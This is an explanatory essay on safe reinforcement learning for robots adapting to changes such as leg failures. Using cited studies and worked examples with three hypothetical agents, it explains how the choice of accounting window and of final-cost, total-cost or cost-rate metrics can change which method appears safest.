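# Counting constraint violations during adaptation in safe reinforcement learning

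## Safe reinforcement learning and the adaptation period

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures progress on its task, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the controller to keep some measure of harm at or below a limit its designer sets. Most of its methods assume that the environment stays the same. If the environment changes after training, the controller has to learn again, and it may break its safety limit many times before it behaves well. How researchers count those violations can determine which method looks safest.

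In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot, the Ant, that loses the use of some of its legs. The Ant earns reward for running east, with a speed limit of 2.6222 metres per second throughout. Every million time steps, they changed whether it could use all four legs, only the front pair, or only the back pair. Commands that make the Ant run on four legs have quite different effects on two, so the controller has to find a new gait without exceeding the speed limit.

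*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to keep a 68 kg four-legged robot walking after an actuator loses power, and tests it on the physical robot on flat ground. Smaller robots often compensate for a disabled leg with fast, aggressive stepping, but this is much less feasible for a 68 kg robot with tighter motor limits.

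### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers call the controller an agent. At each time step it observes a state, such as joint angles and velocities, and takes an action, such as a set of motor torques. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. It is usually a neural network, whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

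Cost is a number, separate from reward, that records unsafe events. For the Ant, it is 1 on every step above the speed limit and 0 on every other step, so an episode's cost is the number of speeding steps. Cost can also measure how unsafe an event is. In another of Coursey and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm must not knock over a coffee mug, and the cost is the angle at which the mug tilts.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. In the form that Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used for their experiments, the agent has to solve

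$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and the expectation is an average over the episodes that the policy would produce. The number d is the cost limit. Ray and colleagues set it to 25, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, so a policy may be unsafe on 25 steps in an episode on average. The Ant thus has two limits that are easy to confuse. The speed limit decides which steps are unsafe, and the cost limit decides how many unsafe steps an episode may contain.

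Notation for the limit varies. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write it as δ and call it the safety budget. Without discounting, the summed cost is a count of unsafe steps. Coursey and colleagues define the expected cost with a discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. At a factor of 0.99, for instance, an unsafe step a hundred steps ahead counts as about 0.37.

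A constraint lets the designer state the acceptable amount of harm directly. Ray and colleagues argue that a designer who instead subtracted a penalty from the reward would have to guess its size. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing, and the designer cannot check before training which of these will happen.

The constraint limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. A policy with a cost of 20 in nine episodes out of ten and 70 in the tenth meets a limit of 25 exactly. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts such expected-cost constraints with hard constraints, which must hold at every time step. Coursey and colleagues chose an expected-cost constraint to study how safety trades off against adaptation, and they name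 rocket engine control as a case that would need a hard constraint.

The formula describes a single policy, but an agent that is still learning passes through many, and the formula does not specify which of them must meet the limit. Ray and colleagues concede that the CMDP does not by itself provide a way to evaluate safety during exploration. Kwon and colleagues set the strictest requirement, at least formally, which is that the expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode of the adaptation. A low expected cost in the tenth episode therefore cannot offset an expected cost above the limit in the third. The expectation for each episode is an average over many repetitions of the whole adaptation.

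### How a shift breaks an unchanged limit

The expected cost of an episode, J(π, p), depends on both the policy π and the dynamics p. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) also indexes the expected total by both, although its constraint keeps a useful quantity above d, whereas the CMDP above keeps a harmful one below it. Training finds a policy for which J(π, p_old) ≤ d, but that inequality does not bound J(π, p_new).

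Suppose an intact robot exceeds its speed limit on 2% of the 1,000 steps in an episode. Its cost is 20, which is within the cost limit of 25. Then a motor fails, and the robot exceeds the speed limit on 20% of the steps. Its cost rises to 200, even though the policy, the speed limit and the cost limit haven't changed.

A shift is any change in the dynamics, task or constraint that the current policy does not fit. The adaptation period is the interaction from the shift until the agent's behaviour has settled under the new conditions. Shifts need not be drastic. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) addresses wear and tear, whose exact form the designer may not know at training time. In an experiment in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), the joint friction of a simulated running robot changes 200,000 steps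 into deployment, and the controllers that cannot adapt struggle from then on.

A shift does not always raise the cost. Coursey and colleagues point out that a poor policy usually keeps to a speed limit because it is slow. An Ant that lies on its back has a cost of zero. Low cost right after a shift can therefore mean that the robot has stopped performing its task, so readers should interpret cost alongside the return. Even so, in the training curves they compare, every method violated its constraint more often at the start of a new task.

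One response is to prepare in advance. Sun and colleagues look for a policy that satisfies the constraint under every dynamics in a stated set, and their bound on violations applies only to that set. However, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, observe that policies trained across widely varied simulations tend to be robust but inefficient on the real machine. They also note that engineers usually freeze a policy at deployment, while temperature, lighting and wear keep changing the system.

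### Three ways to adapt

An agent that does adapt can update its parameters, condition on its recent history, or re-estimate a model that it uses for planning.

An agent that adapts by updating its parameters is still training. It runs some episodes, uses them to estimate how each parameter affects return and cost, changes the parameters slightly, and repeats. Josifovski and colleagues did this with an industrial robot arm that had first learned to reach targets in simulation. During adaptation, the arm ran ten episodes of at most ten seconds before each update, with ten updates and therefore a hundred episodes per target. Each update was designed to reduce only cost if the measured cost was clearly above the limit, to increase only reward if it was clearly below, and to balance the two in a band around the limit, with a correction where they conflicted. They also tightened the cost limit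 to a tenth of its pretraining value to reduce unsafe exploration, and penalized changes to the parameters that had mattered most in simulation.

This scheme corrects for cost after the episodes that incurred it. Ray and colleagues see it as a basic limitation that standard methods using neither a model nor stored experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

In-context adaptation, or conditioning on recent history, keeps the network's parameters fixed. The network receives the current state and a growing record of its past actions and their results, and it has learned to use that record through training on many different tasks. Kwon and colleagues write the policy as π_θ(· | S, H), where the parameters θ stay fixed and only the history H grows. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one such network on randomly generated simulated robots and then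 ran it on real ones. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, a fault absent from training, the robot switched to walking on its other three legs. A six-layer network of this design can use up to 896 time steps of experience, or about 18 seconds.

Adapting in seconds is much faster than taking a hundred episodes per target, but the robot can still fail while it adapts. When LocoFormer could not adapt within one attempt, the robot fell, then used its memory of earlier attempts to do better in later ones. (Liu and colleagues call each attempt a trial and a group of trials an episode, so one of their trials is an episode in the usual sense.) Their objective contains only reward, with no separate cost or cost limit. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied in-context adaptation to the CMDP. The agent should keep its cost below a budget that the user specifies, even on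 tasks unlike those it trained on.

Another approach is to plan with a model. In *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025), the controller uses rigid-body equations plus an unknown term for whatever they leave out, such as a payload or uneven ground. At each step it simulates the motion a short time ahead, picks the control input with the best predicted result, and updates its estimate of the unknown term. *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019) describes a version that learns the whole model from recorded motion and periodically retrains it on all the data recorded so far. The learned model is known to be reliable only near that data. Elsewhere, the planner may choose an action that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. Just after a leg fails, much of what the robot can do is presumably far from the recorded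 data.

The categories can overlap. For example, the changed-friction experiment paired a frozen policy with an adaptive lower-level controller meant to make the altered joints respond as the old ones had. But all these methods need experience of the new conditions before they can respond to them, and some of that experience may be unsafe.

### Violations on hardware and in a simulator

Whether those violations matter depends on where they happen. An engineer could simulate the damaged robot, retrain the policy in simulation, and load only the finished policy onto the real one. The simulated robot could speed and crash thousands of times without doing any real harm. Ray and colleagues agree that dangerous exploration is usually not a concern when all training happens in a simulator. But they expected simulators to be inadequate for some problems, especially those involving people. They expected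 training for these problems to move into the real world, where the same exploration could cause unacceptable harm.

Each constraint violation on hardware is a physical event. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) list the drawbacks of trial and error on hardware: somebody has to reset the robot, parts break, and some outcomes are irreversible, including harm to people who share the workspace. They write that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while it collects experience. They recommend testing immediately after each update, because averages over the final policy can hide failures.

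*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) cites two physical robots that learned to walk without disaster. A six-legged robot learned within 20 minutes and never fell, because its spare legs kept it stable. A four-legged robot took about as long, helped by a separate policy for getting up again. These results are encouraging, but each robot had either a favourable body or a recovery routine. According to the same paper, nobody has yet achieved a guarantee of near-zero violations during learning.

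The Ant was only simulated, so its steps above the speed limit matter only as a proxy for what a real robot would go through. They are still worth counting if the aim is to learn which methods could adapt safely on hardware. A study could report the final cost, meaning the mean episode cost once the agent has adapted, or the total cost, meaning the sum of all costs incurred during adaptation. The two measures can favour different agents.

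### Three agents after the same shift

Suppose three agents encounter the same shift and then run for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 25 per episode. All three agents earn the same return, so they differ only in safety.

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 120 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 every time |
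| Agent B | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 every time |
| Agent C | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 and 50 in turn |

Which agent is safest depends on how long the robot will run and how many unsafe steps it can survive. Agent A begins far worse than the others but stays well within the limit from the fourth episode on. Agent B never meets the limit, but misses it by only one unsafe step. Agent C has some episodes with no unsafe steps and others with twice the limit, and shows no sign of settling on either. If the robot will work for years after the shift, A's bad start may be acceptable, but if 200 unsafe steps in one episode are enough to wreck it, A is the worst choice of the three.

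## Which experience counts

The accounting window is the stretch of experience whose constraint violations count toward a reported metric. Agent A has 380 unsafe steps in its first three episodes and 30 in the next three, so its total depends heavily on which episodes the window includes. Moving one edge of the window by a few episodes can reverse a ranking of agents.

### Where the window starts

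An experimenter could start counting at the shift, when the agent detects it, or when the agent first updates its policy. Suppose agent A detects the shift at the end of episode 1 and makes its first update after episode 2. Counting from detection omits 200 of the 380 unsafe steps agent A takes before it settles, and counting from the first update omits 320.

Starting the count at detection or at the first update also favours slow agents. Until a poor detector registers the shift, the old policy keeps running under the new dynamics, and a count that starts at detection omits every violation during that delay. Long gaps between updates have the same effect on a count that starts at the first update. Such a count would leave out ten episodes for the industrial arm of Josifovski and colleagues, and it could never begin for an in-context agent, which makes no updates. Counting from the shift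 avoids all of these problems.

In a simulation, the experimenter schedules the shift and knows the exact step when it happens. On hardware, a failed motor may leave a timestamp in the log, but a joint that wears out over months won't. For the worn joint, an engineer could count from the last inspection that found it sound, which risks including too much experience rather than too little. The detection delay is worth reporting separately, because it shows how many of the violations happened before the agent detected the shift.

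### Where the window ends

The simplest choice is to stop counting after a fixed number of environment steps following the shift, the same for every agent. Steps are more reliable than episodes because a fall often ends an episode early. If episodes last up to 1,000 steps, an agent that always falls after 100 steps gets through 20 episodes in 2,000 steps, while one that stays upright takes 20,000.

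The length still matters. After 21 episodes, agent B has a lower total cost than agent A, 546 to 560, but after 22 episodes A's total is lower, 570 to 572. An experimenter should therefore fix the length before seeing results, preferably based on how long the robot will have to work under the new conditions.

The alternative is to stop counting once the agent has recovered. If C₁, C₂ and so on are its costs in the episodes after the shift, and recovery means *m* episodes in a row at or below the limit *d*, then the recovery time in episodes is

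$$R_m = \min\{\, n \ge 0 : C_{n+1}, \ldots, C_{n+m} \le d \,\}.$$

This is a reasonable definition of recovery time, but a poor way to end a window for counting costs, because slower agents get longer windows. Suppose an agent slower than A has a cost of 30 in each of its first 14 episodes and 10 in every episode after that. If each window closes at recovery, A looks safer, with a total of 380 over three episodes against the slower agent's 420 over fourteen. But over the same 20 episodes, A has 550 and the slower agent 480. A's window leaves out the ten unsafe steps it has in each episode after recovery. Dividing by the length of each window doesn't help, since the slower agent then averages 30 per episode against A's 127.

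The recovery time itself depends on the rule. For the three agents, the number of episodes before recovery is:

| Rule for recovery | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One episode at or below the limit | 3 | more than 20 | 0 |
| Three such episodes in a row | 3 | more than 20 | more than 20 |
| Four consecutive episodes with a mean at or below the limit | 2 | more than 20 | 0 |

Agent C is either safe at once or not safe within 20 episodes, depending on whether the limit applies to each episode or to an average. A CMDP limits the average, so the last rule is closest to the formal constraint. But it counts A as recovered from episode 3 onward, even though that episode has a cost of 60.

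A short run of safe episodes can occur by luck. An agent whose episodes have a cost of 0 or 60 with equal chance has an expected cost of 30, which is over the limit. Even if it learns nothing, it still needs an average of only 14 episodes to complete three safe ones in a row. Requiring five in a row raises that average to 62.

Agent B never recovers, and averaging only the runs that do recover would reward failure. If one method recovers after three episodes in six runs out of ten and never in the other four, its average over the successful runs is 3. A method that takes five episodes in all ten runs looks slower. It would be better to record B's recovery time as "more than 20 episodes", along with its cost up to that point, and to report what share of runs had recovered by each episode. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) describes a recovery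 metric whose design rested on an assumption that performance would bounce back after a drop. (It measures the time to regain the earlier performance, so an agent could meet a cost limit and still not count as recovered.)

The choice of endpoint would matter less for an algorithm that stayed safe throughout. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents an algorithm meant to return a safe policy whenever it is stopped. The paper shows that, with enough episodes per update, the algorithm turns a safe policy into another safe policy with high probability. After a shift, though, the agent may not have a safe policy to start from.

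### Starting safe and becoming safe

*Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) defines two safety measures for transfer learning, in which an agent carries over what it learned on a source task to a target task. Both measures compare the transferred agent with one that learns the target task from scratch. The safety jump-start is how much closer to the limit the transferred agent's expected cost is in the first episodes. The Δ time to safety is the difference in the number of interactions the two agents need to become safe. If the transferred agent starts below the limit, the jump-start is only the gap between the from-scratch agent's expected cost and the limit, and the Δ time to safety is the total number of interactions the from-scratch agent needs to become safe. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), a paper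 version of this work, makes a large jump-start an explicit aim.

If A is the agent that learns from scratch and B is the transferred one, comparing their first episodes gives B a jump-start of 174 out of a possible 175. Yet B never becomes safe, so it has no time to safety. C scores the full 175 and, judged on its first episode alone, also saves three episodes, even though its second episode has a cost of twice the limit. Jump-start also depends on the baseline. If the agent learning from scratch had begun at 300, B's jump-start would be 274 without any change in B, so the initial cost is worth reporting alongside the comparison.

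An agent that starts out safe can still violate constraints while it learns. Yang pretrained two standard constrained algorithms, CPO and SAC-Lag, then trained them on a new reward in simulated navigation tasks. Pretraining did not make them safer while they learned the new reward, and Yang suggests it may have done harm.

### Training episodes and test episodes

Many studies measure safety in separate test episodes, with learning switched off and often without exploration noise, the random variation that helps an agent discover better actions. Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safe exploration should cover all of the agent's actual experience, so they chose cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training.

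The cost during training can be much higher than the test cost. Suppose the simulated Ant's policy runs at exactly 2.5 metres per second without noise, and noise makes its speed normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a test without noise, the cost is zero. During training, the Ant exceeds its speed limit of 2.6222 metres per second on about 11% of steps, or about 111 steps in an episode of 1,000, which is more than four times a cost limit of 25.

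Test episodes can also look worse than training. Yang first trained a guide, a policy that explores safely without knowing the target task, and then trained a second policy, the student, on that task. In the most successful version, the guide took over for the rest of an episode after the student's first unsafe step. Yang recorded the cost of whichever policy was acting during training, and tested the student alone for 100 episodes after each block of training.

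In the simplest of the three navigation tasks, Yang also tried letting only one of the two policies act during training. When only the student acted, it exceeded the limit early on but eventually tested safe. When only the guide acted, training stayed safe, but the student failed to learn a safe and optimal policy. A rival method that relied on expert intervention also stayed safe throughout training, but the policy it trained wasn't safe on its own. Violations during training therefore matter for deciding whether to let a robot learn in a workshop, and violations during testing matter for deciding whether to remove the guide afterwards.

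Research on lifelong learning makes a similar distinction when measuring reward. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) uses one group of metrics that covers only periodic evaluation blocks and another that also covers the learning between them.

Yang's procedure involves up to 100,000 test steps after each block of training, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On a physical robot, those steps would also carry risk, so their costs would belong in the total.

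### Free exploration episodes

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give its objective as

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{\tau \in D_{K:H}} G(\tau)\,\Big|\, f_\theta, M\Big]\Big].$$

Here M is a task from the distribution p(M), f with parameters θ is the learned adaptation procedure, and D is the series of episodes it goes through on that task. G(τ) is the discounted return of episode τ, and H is the length of the series. The sum starts at episode K, counting from zero, so it leaves out the returns of the first K episodes and includes every episode when K is zero.

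The convention of giving agents free episodes before evaluation dates back to at least 2017, when *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* let an agent use K episodes to adapt to a new task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) still describes a setting in which agents may have k free episodes "to explore without consequence" before their evaluation. It also describes the alternative of adding up the return from the first attempt onward.

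Free episodes are often sensible for reward, because a robot that scores badly while it explores may have lost nothing important. But a robot that falls down the stairs in a free episode is still broken. If a study applied the same sum to costs with K set to 3, agent A's result would show only ten unsafe steps per episode and leave out its first 380.

Free episodes can also change what the agent learns to do. Beck and colleagues note that they allow more risk-taking. An agent that isn't penalized for early costs has no reason to avoid a dangerous action that reveals something useful about the task. A designer could ignore the return in the first K episodes but still count every cost from the first step. If early costs aren't counted, a claim of safe adaptation covers only the episodes after the first K, and readers need to know both K and the cost incurred in those first K episodes.

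In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) call exploration safe only if every policy the algorithm deploys on the new task satisfies the constraint. They report that Cho and Sun guaranteed safety for the adapted policy but not for the exploration that produced it, and that Xu and Zhu guaranteed safety during exploration but assumed the new task was known.

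Ni and Kamgarpour's own algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin on every task in a family, then gradually mixes in policies with higher reward. Such a starting policy may not exist if the family includes severe damage. Each run also uses one policy throughout, drawn at random from the mixture. The constraint applies to the average over these draws, so an individual run could use a policy that violates it. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) instead requires safety at every state the agent visits. It contrasts this with earlier guarantees that hold on average over tasks, which presumably allow unsafe adaptation on an individual task.

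In *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation*, Guan, Xue and colleagues (2024) cap exploration by ending each exploratory episode once its cost passes a threshold at or slightly above the limit. Their agent then uses the best of these episodes to work out which task it faces. With the limit scaled to 1, its average cost after adaptation was 0.45 across six simulated environments, compared with 3.86 for the FOCAL baseline.

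Those averages come from ten evaluation episodes, so they exclude violations during exploration. The method tries up to about ten exploratory episodes for each training task, so an example with three training tasks could involve 30 episodes, each of which may reach the limit before it is cut off. The cap makes this much better than unlimited exploration, but 30 episodes at the limit could still cause more total harm than the evaluation suggests. Cutting off an episode is also easier in a simulator than on a robot that is already moving too fast.

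### Violations before the window opens

An agent can adapt safely because it was allowed to behave unsafely earlier. Ni and Kamgarpour allow violations throughout training, which takes place offline, for example in a simulator. Yang leaves the guide's training out of the evaluation because it happens in a controlled environment. This is fair if the environment is simulated, but Yang's examples also include laboratories.

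Yang points out that one guide can help train many students, so it would be unfair to count all of its training against the first. Suppose training the guide on a physical test rig takes 5,000 unsafe steps and saves 300 on each later task. The total is then lower with the guide only if it is used for at least 17 tasks. An unsafe step behind a laboratory fence may also be much less serious than one near a passer-by, so I would be wary of any single sum. Separate totals for each place are more informative.

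Yang's guide also requires the source and target tasks to have the same safety dynamics, so that whatever was safe in one is safe in the other. A shift can break this assumption. If a robot's leg fails, for example, the guide itself may become unsafe, and the earlier violations will have led to less protection than expected.

Recorded data can have a similar history. Guan and colleagues train on data that other policies collected in advance, so their agent has no unsafe interactions during training. If those policies had run on real robots, any violations would have happened before training began. These would be easy to report by adding up the costs, which such a dataset records for each step.

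Unsafe steps during tuning are harder to trace. Learning algorithms have settings, or hyperparameters, such as the size of each update and the number of episodes between updates. An engineer who tries 20 combinations on the real robot and publishes only the best run leaves 19 runs out of the count. If each run had as many unsafe steps as agent A's 20 episodes, the robot would have taken 11,000 unsafe steps, but the published total would be 550. The published run would probably also look safer than a fresh run with the same settings, because the best of 20 runs is partly a result of luck. The fresh run would therefore give a fairer estimate of how many unsafe steps those settings lead to.

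## Final cost, total cost and cost rate

Suppose an agent runs *n* episodes after a shift, and episode *k* has T_k steps and a cost of C_k. If the final cost F covers the last *m* episodes, then F, the total cost S and the cost rate ρ are:

$$F_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=n-m+1}^{n} C_k, \qquad S_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} C_k, \qquad \rho = \frac{S_n}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} T_k}.$$

For the three example agents, over 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, the results are:

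| | Final cost (last two episodes) | Total cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 550 | 0.0275 |
| Agent B | 26 | 520 | 0.0260 |
| Agent C | 25 | 500 | 0.0250 |

Agent A has the lowest final cost and the highest total cost. Most of its unsafe steps come in the first three episodes, which the final cost doesn't include. Total cost and cost rate put the agents in the same order, as they always do when every agent runs for the same number of steps.

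The final cost also depends on *m*. Agent C has a final cost of 50 over its last episode, 25 over its last two and 33 over its last three, so it meets the limit of 25 only when *m* is even. Separate test episodes may not help, because if C switches between a safe policy and an unsafe one, a test measures only the last policy. The result is then 0 or 50, however many test episodes the experimenter runs.

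The average cost per episode can be low even when the cost rate is high, because unsafe episodes may end early. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses the average cost of all training episodes. When episodes have a fixed length, this equals the cost rate times the length, which gives 27.5 for A, 26 for B and 25 for C. But if a robot ends every episode by falling after 100 steps, 10 of them unsafe, its average cost is 10 per episode, well within the limit. Its cost rate is 0.1, four times the rate the limit allows over a full episode.

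### When final cost is enough

Final cost is a good measure if violations before the last episodes do no harm. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, argues that this holds for training in simulation. The paper's 16 simulated tasks include one in which a robot collects apples and has to avoid bombs. Gronauer ignores violations during training and checks only whether the finished policy meets the limit, because what matters to an engineer is that the policy is safe when it first runs on a real robot. Failure in the simulator is even desirable, since the agent can learn from it.

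The amount of training supports this choice. The longest task takes 1,500 rounds of 64,000 steps, or 96 million steps, and Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings for each constrained algorithm, with four random seeds per combination. Nobody would run this much training on a physical robot. None of the algorithms avoided violations throughout training, and Gronauer warns that algorithms of this type may be unsuitable for real robots that must satisfy their constraints at all times.

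Final results alone can hide very different behavior during training. On the Humanoid Velocity task in *CRAX* (2026), another simulated benchmark, every method met the limit at the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

Gronauer also treats the limit as pass or fail, and ranks the algorithms that pass by return alone. Under this rule, A and C would tie, because they have equal returns and both meet the limit. B would rank below them because it exceeds the limit by 4%. An algorithm called primal-dual optimization failed by a similar margin on one of the tasks, finishing with a cost 3% over the limit.

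The argument from simulation applies only to shifts that the simulator can reproduce. If the robot has started to limp for an unknown reason, it may have to adapt on the real floor.

Final cost is also a good guide when the adaptation is short and the agent then stays in service for a long time. If agent A works for 10,000 episodes after the shift, its total cost is 100,350, of which only 350 comes from its bad start. Agent B's total over the same period is 260,000. Choosing A for its final cost would therefore have been right, provided the robot survived the first three episodes.

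### The break-even horizon

How long the service has to be depends on the agents. Suppose an agent settles at a cost of *f* per episode, and its costs before settling add up to *E* more than they would have at that level. Its total cost over *H* episodes, once it has settled, is

$$S_H = E + fH.$$

Agent A's first three episodes have 190, 110 and 50 more unsafe steps than a later one, so its *E* is 350, and its *f* is 10. For B, *E* is zero and *f* is 26. A has the lower total when 350 + 10H < 26H, or H > 21.875, which first happens at episode 22.

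More generally, if agent 1 has the worse start and agent 2 has the higher settled cost, their totals are equal at

$$H^{*} = \frac{E_1 - E_2}{f_2 - f_1}.$$

This is the break-even horizon, and it's very sensitive to the difference between the settled costs. If B settled at 12 instead of 26, A would need 175 episodes to catch up. If B's true settled cost were 11, A would need 350, and if it were 13, about 117. An experimenter who measures final costs to within one unsafe step per episode therefore can't say much about which of two similar agents will do less harm over a few hundred episodes.

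The crossover with agent C is less clear-cut because C's cost comes in bursts. A's total is first lower than C's at episode 24 (590 versus 600). The totals are equal at episode 25, and A's remains lower from episode 26.

If the robot takes 50 steps per second, 22 episodes last a little over seven minutes, which is short for a robot that has lost a motor for good. But if the conditions change again every five minutes, or every 15 episodes, A never catches up. It has 500 unsafe steps after each change and B has 390, assuming each responds the same way every time. In the Ant experiments of Coursey and colleagues, the conditions changed every million steps, or 1,000 of these episodes. On that schedule, A would have 10,350 unsafe steps between changes and B would have 26,000.

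To calculate the total cost over any longer horizon, readers need both the total cost S_n over *n* episodes and the final cost F, measured after the agent has settled. They first find the early excess, E = S_n − nF, which for A is 550 − 20 × 10 = 350. They then add F for each episode in the longer horizon.

### When early harm cannot be repaid

Adding up costs assumes that unsafe steps are interchangeable, so that fewer later can make up for more now. This may be reasonable for wear, if each hard landing slightly shortens the life of the landing gear. A designer can test the assumption by asking whether one extra unsafe step today would be acceptable in return for two fewer next week.

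Timing can matter even if every unsafe step is equally dangerous. Suppose each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the robot, independently of the others. The chance of surviving *N* unsafe steps is then 0.999^N, which depends only on the total. After 22 episodes, A and B have nearly equal totals, so each has a little over a 56% chance of having survived. But A takes most of its risk at the start, so it has a 68% chance of surviving the first three episodes, compared with 92% for B. Over the 22 episodes, B would therefore get more work done on average before it broke.

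Total cost shouldn't be used to compare agents if early harm ends the robot's service or is too serious for later safety to offset. If 200 unsafe steps in one episode wreck the robot, agent A never starts episode 2, and the sum 350 + 10H includes episodes that won't happen. If a robot injures someone in its first episode, a thousand safe episodes don't make up for it. The designer should first rule out agents that cause this kind of harm, then compare the total costs of the rest.

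This is easy to overlook in a simulator, which can reset the robot after a crash that would have destroyed a real one. The simulated agent then completes thousands of safe episodes, and its total cost can compare well with that of a more cautious agent.

### Safety Gym's three metrics

Before 2019, researchers had no agreed way to compare safety during training. According to Ray and colleagues, some compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. Others used a total cost, the number of times the agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues proposed a standard protocol along with Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments in which a robot moves through clutter to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. OpenAI's public announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having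 to experience any.

The protocol has three metrics: the return of the final policy, the final policy's average cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. Every unsafe step has the same cost, whether the robot enters a marked danger zone or touches a moving object.

Ray and colleagues call their choice of a rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, that a rate is more intuitive than a total, and that it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It is also easy to relate to the limit. If T is the average episode length, the average training episode meets the limit when

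$$\rho\, T \le d.$$

With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the highest acceptable rate is 0.025. Of the three example agents, only C meets this condition.

The cost rate also includes costs below the limit. Ray and colleagues prefer this to counting only the excess, because equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. Counting only the excess would give an agent with 24 unsafe steps in every episode the same score as an agent with none.

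This argument is hard to reconcile with the same paper's reason for favouring constraints. Ray and colleagues write that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost makes the system no safer in any useful way, and they identify this point with the cost limit. If so, cutting an agent's cost from 25 to 5 brings no useful gain in safety, yet it improves the agent's cost rate. Counting every unsafe step makes more sense if the limit is a compromise between harm and reward, because unsafe steps below the limit are then still harmful. This seems the more natural way to interpret the limit for a robot that speeds near people.

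Ray and colleagues also suggest rules for combining the metrics, although they accept that other rules may suit other situations. An agent that fails to meet the limit ranks below every agent that meets it. When two agents meet it after the same amount of training, one dominates the other if it does better on return or cost rate and at least as well on the other metric.

If the final cost is averaged over the last two episodes, these rules rank B last in the example because its final cost is 26. A and C both pass and have equal returns, so C ranks first because its cost rate is lower. The rules therefore rank C as the safest agent, even though it takes twice the permitted number of unsafe steps in every second episode. If the final cost were averaged over the last three episodes, C would fail and A would rank first. One extra episode changes the result, which is a reason to average over many.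 To reduce noise, Ray and colleagues averaged the last five rounds of training when they calculated the reference returns and costs for normalizing their results.

### How a long run hides a bad start

Ray and colleagues concede that when runs have very different lengths, a much longer one can "average away" its early violations. For agent A, the effect looks like this:

| Episodes after the shift | Total cost | Cost rate | Share of total from the early excess |
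|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 550 | 0.0275 | 64% |
| 100 | 1,350 | 0.0135 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 10,350 | 0.01035 | 3.4% |
| 10,000 | 100,350 | 0.010035 | 0.35% |

The robot has the same 350 extra unsafe steps in every row. A's cost rate is above the acceptable 0.025 after 20 episodes, but about half of that after 100.

Safety Gym's training runs are long enough for a low cost rate to hide much worse behaviour early in training. The two simpler robots train for 10 million steps, and a four-legged one called Doggo trains for 100 million. A rate of 0.025 allows 250,000 unsafe steps for each of the simpler robots and 2.5 million for Doggo. A simpler robot could be unsafe on every step of its first 151 episodes, then settle at a cost of 10 per episode, and still finish with a rate just under 0.025. Doggo could do the same for 1,515 episodes.

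For runs of equal length, cost rate ranks agents in the same order as total cost, but early differences can still become too small to detect. After 10,000 episodes, an agent with a cost of 10 per episode from the start would have a rate of 0.010000, compared with 0.010035 for A. With only three random seeds per environment, as in Ray and colleagues' experiments, normal variation between runs would probably hide this difference.

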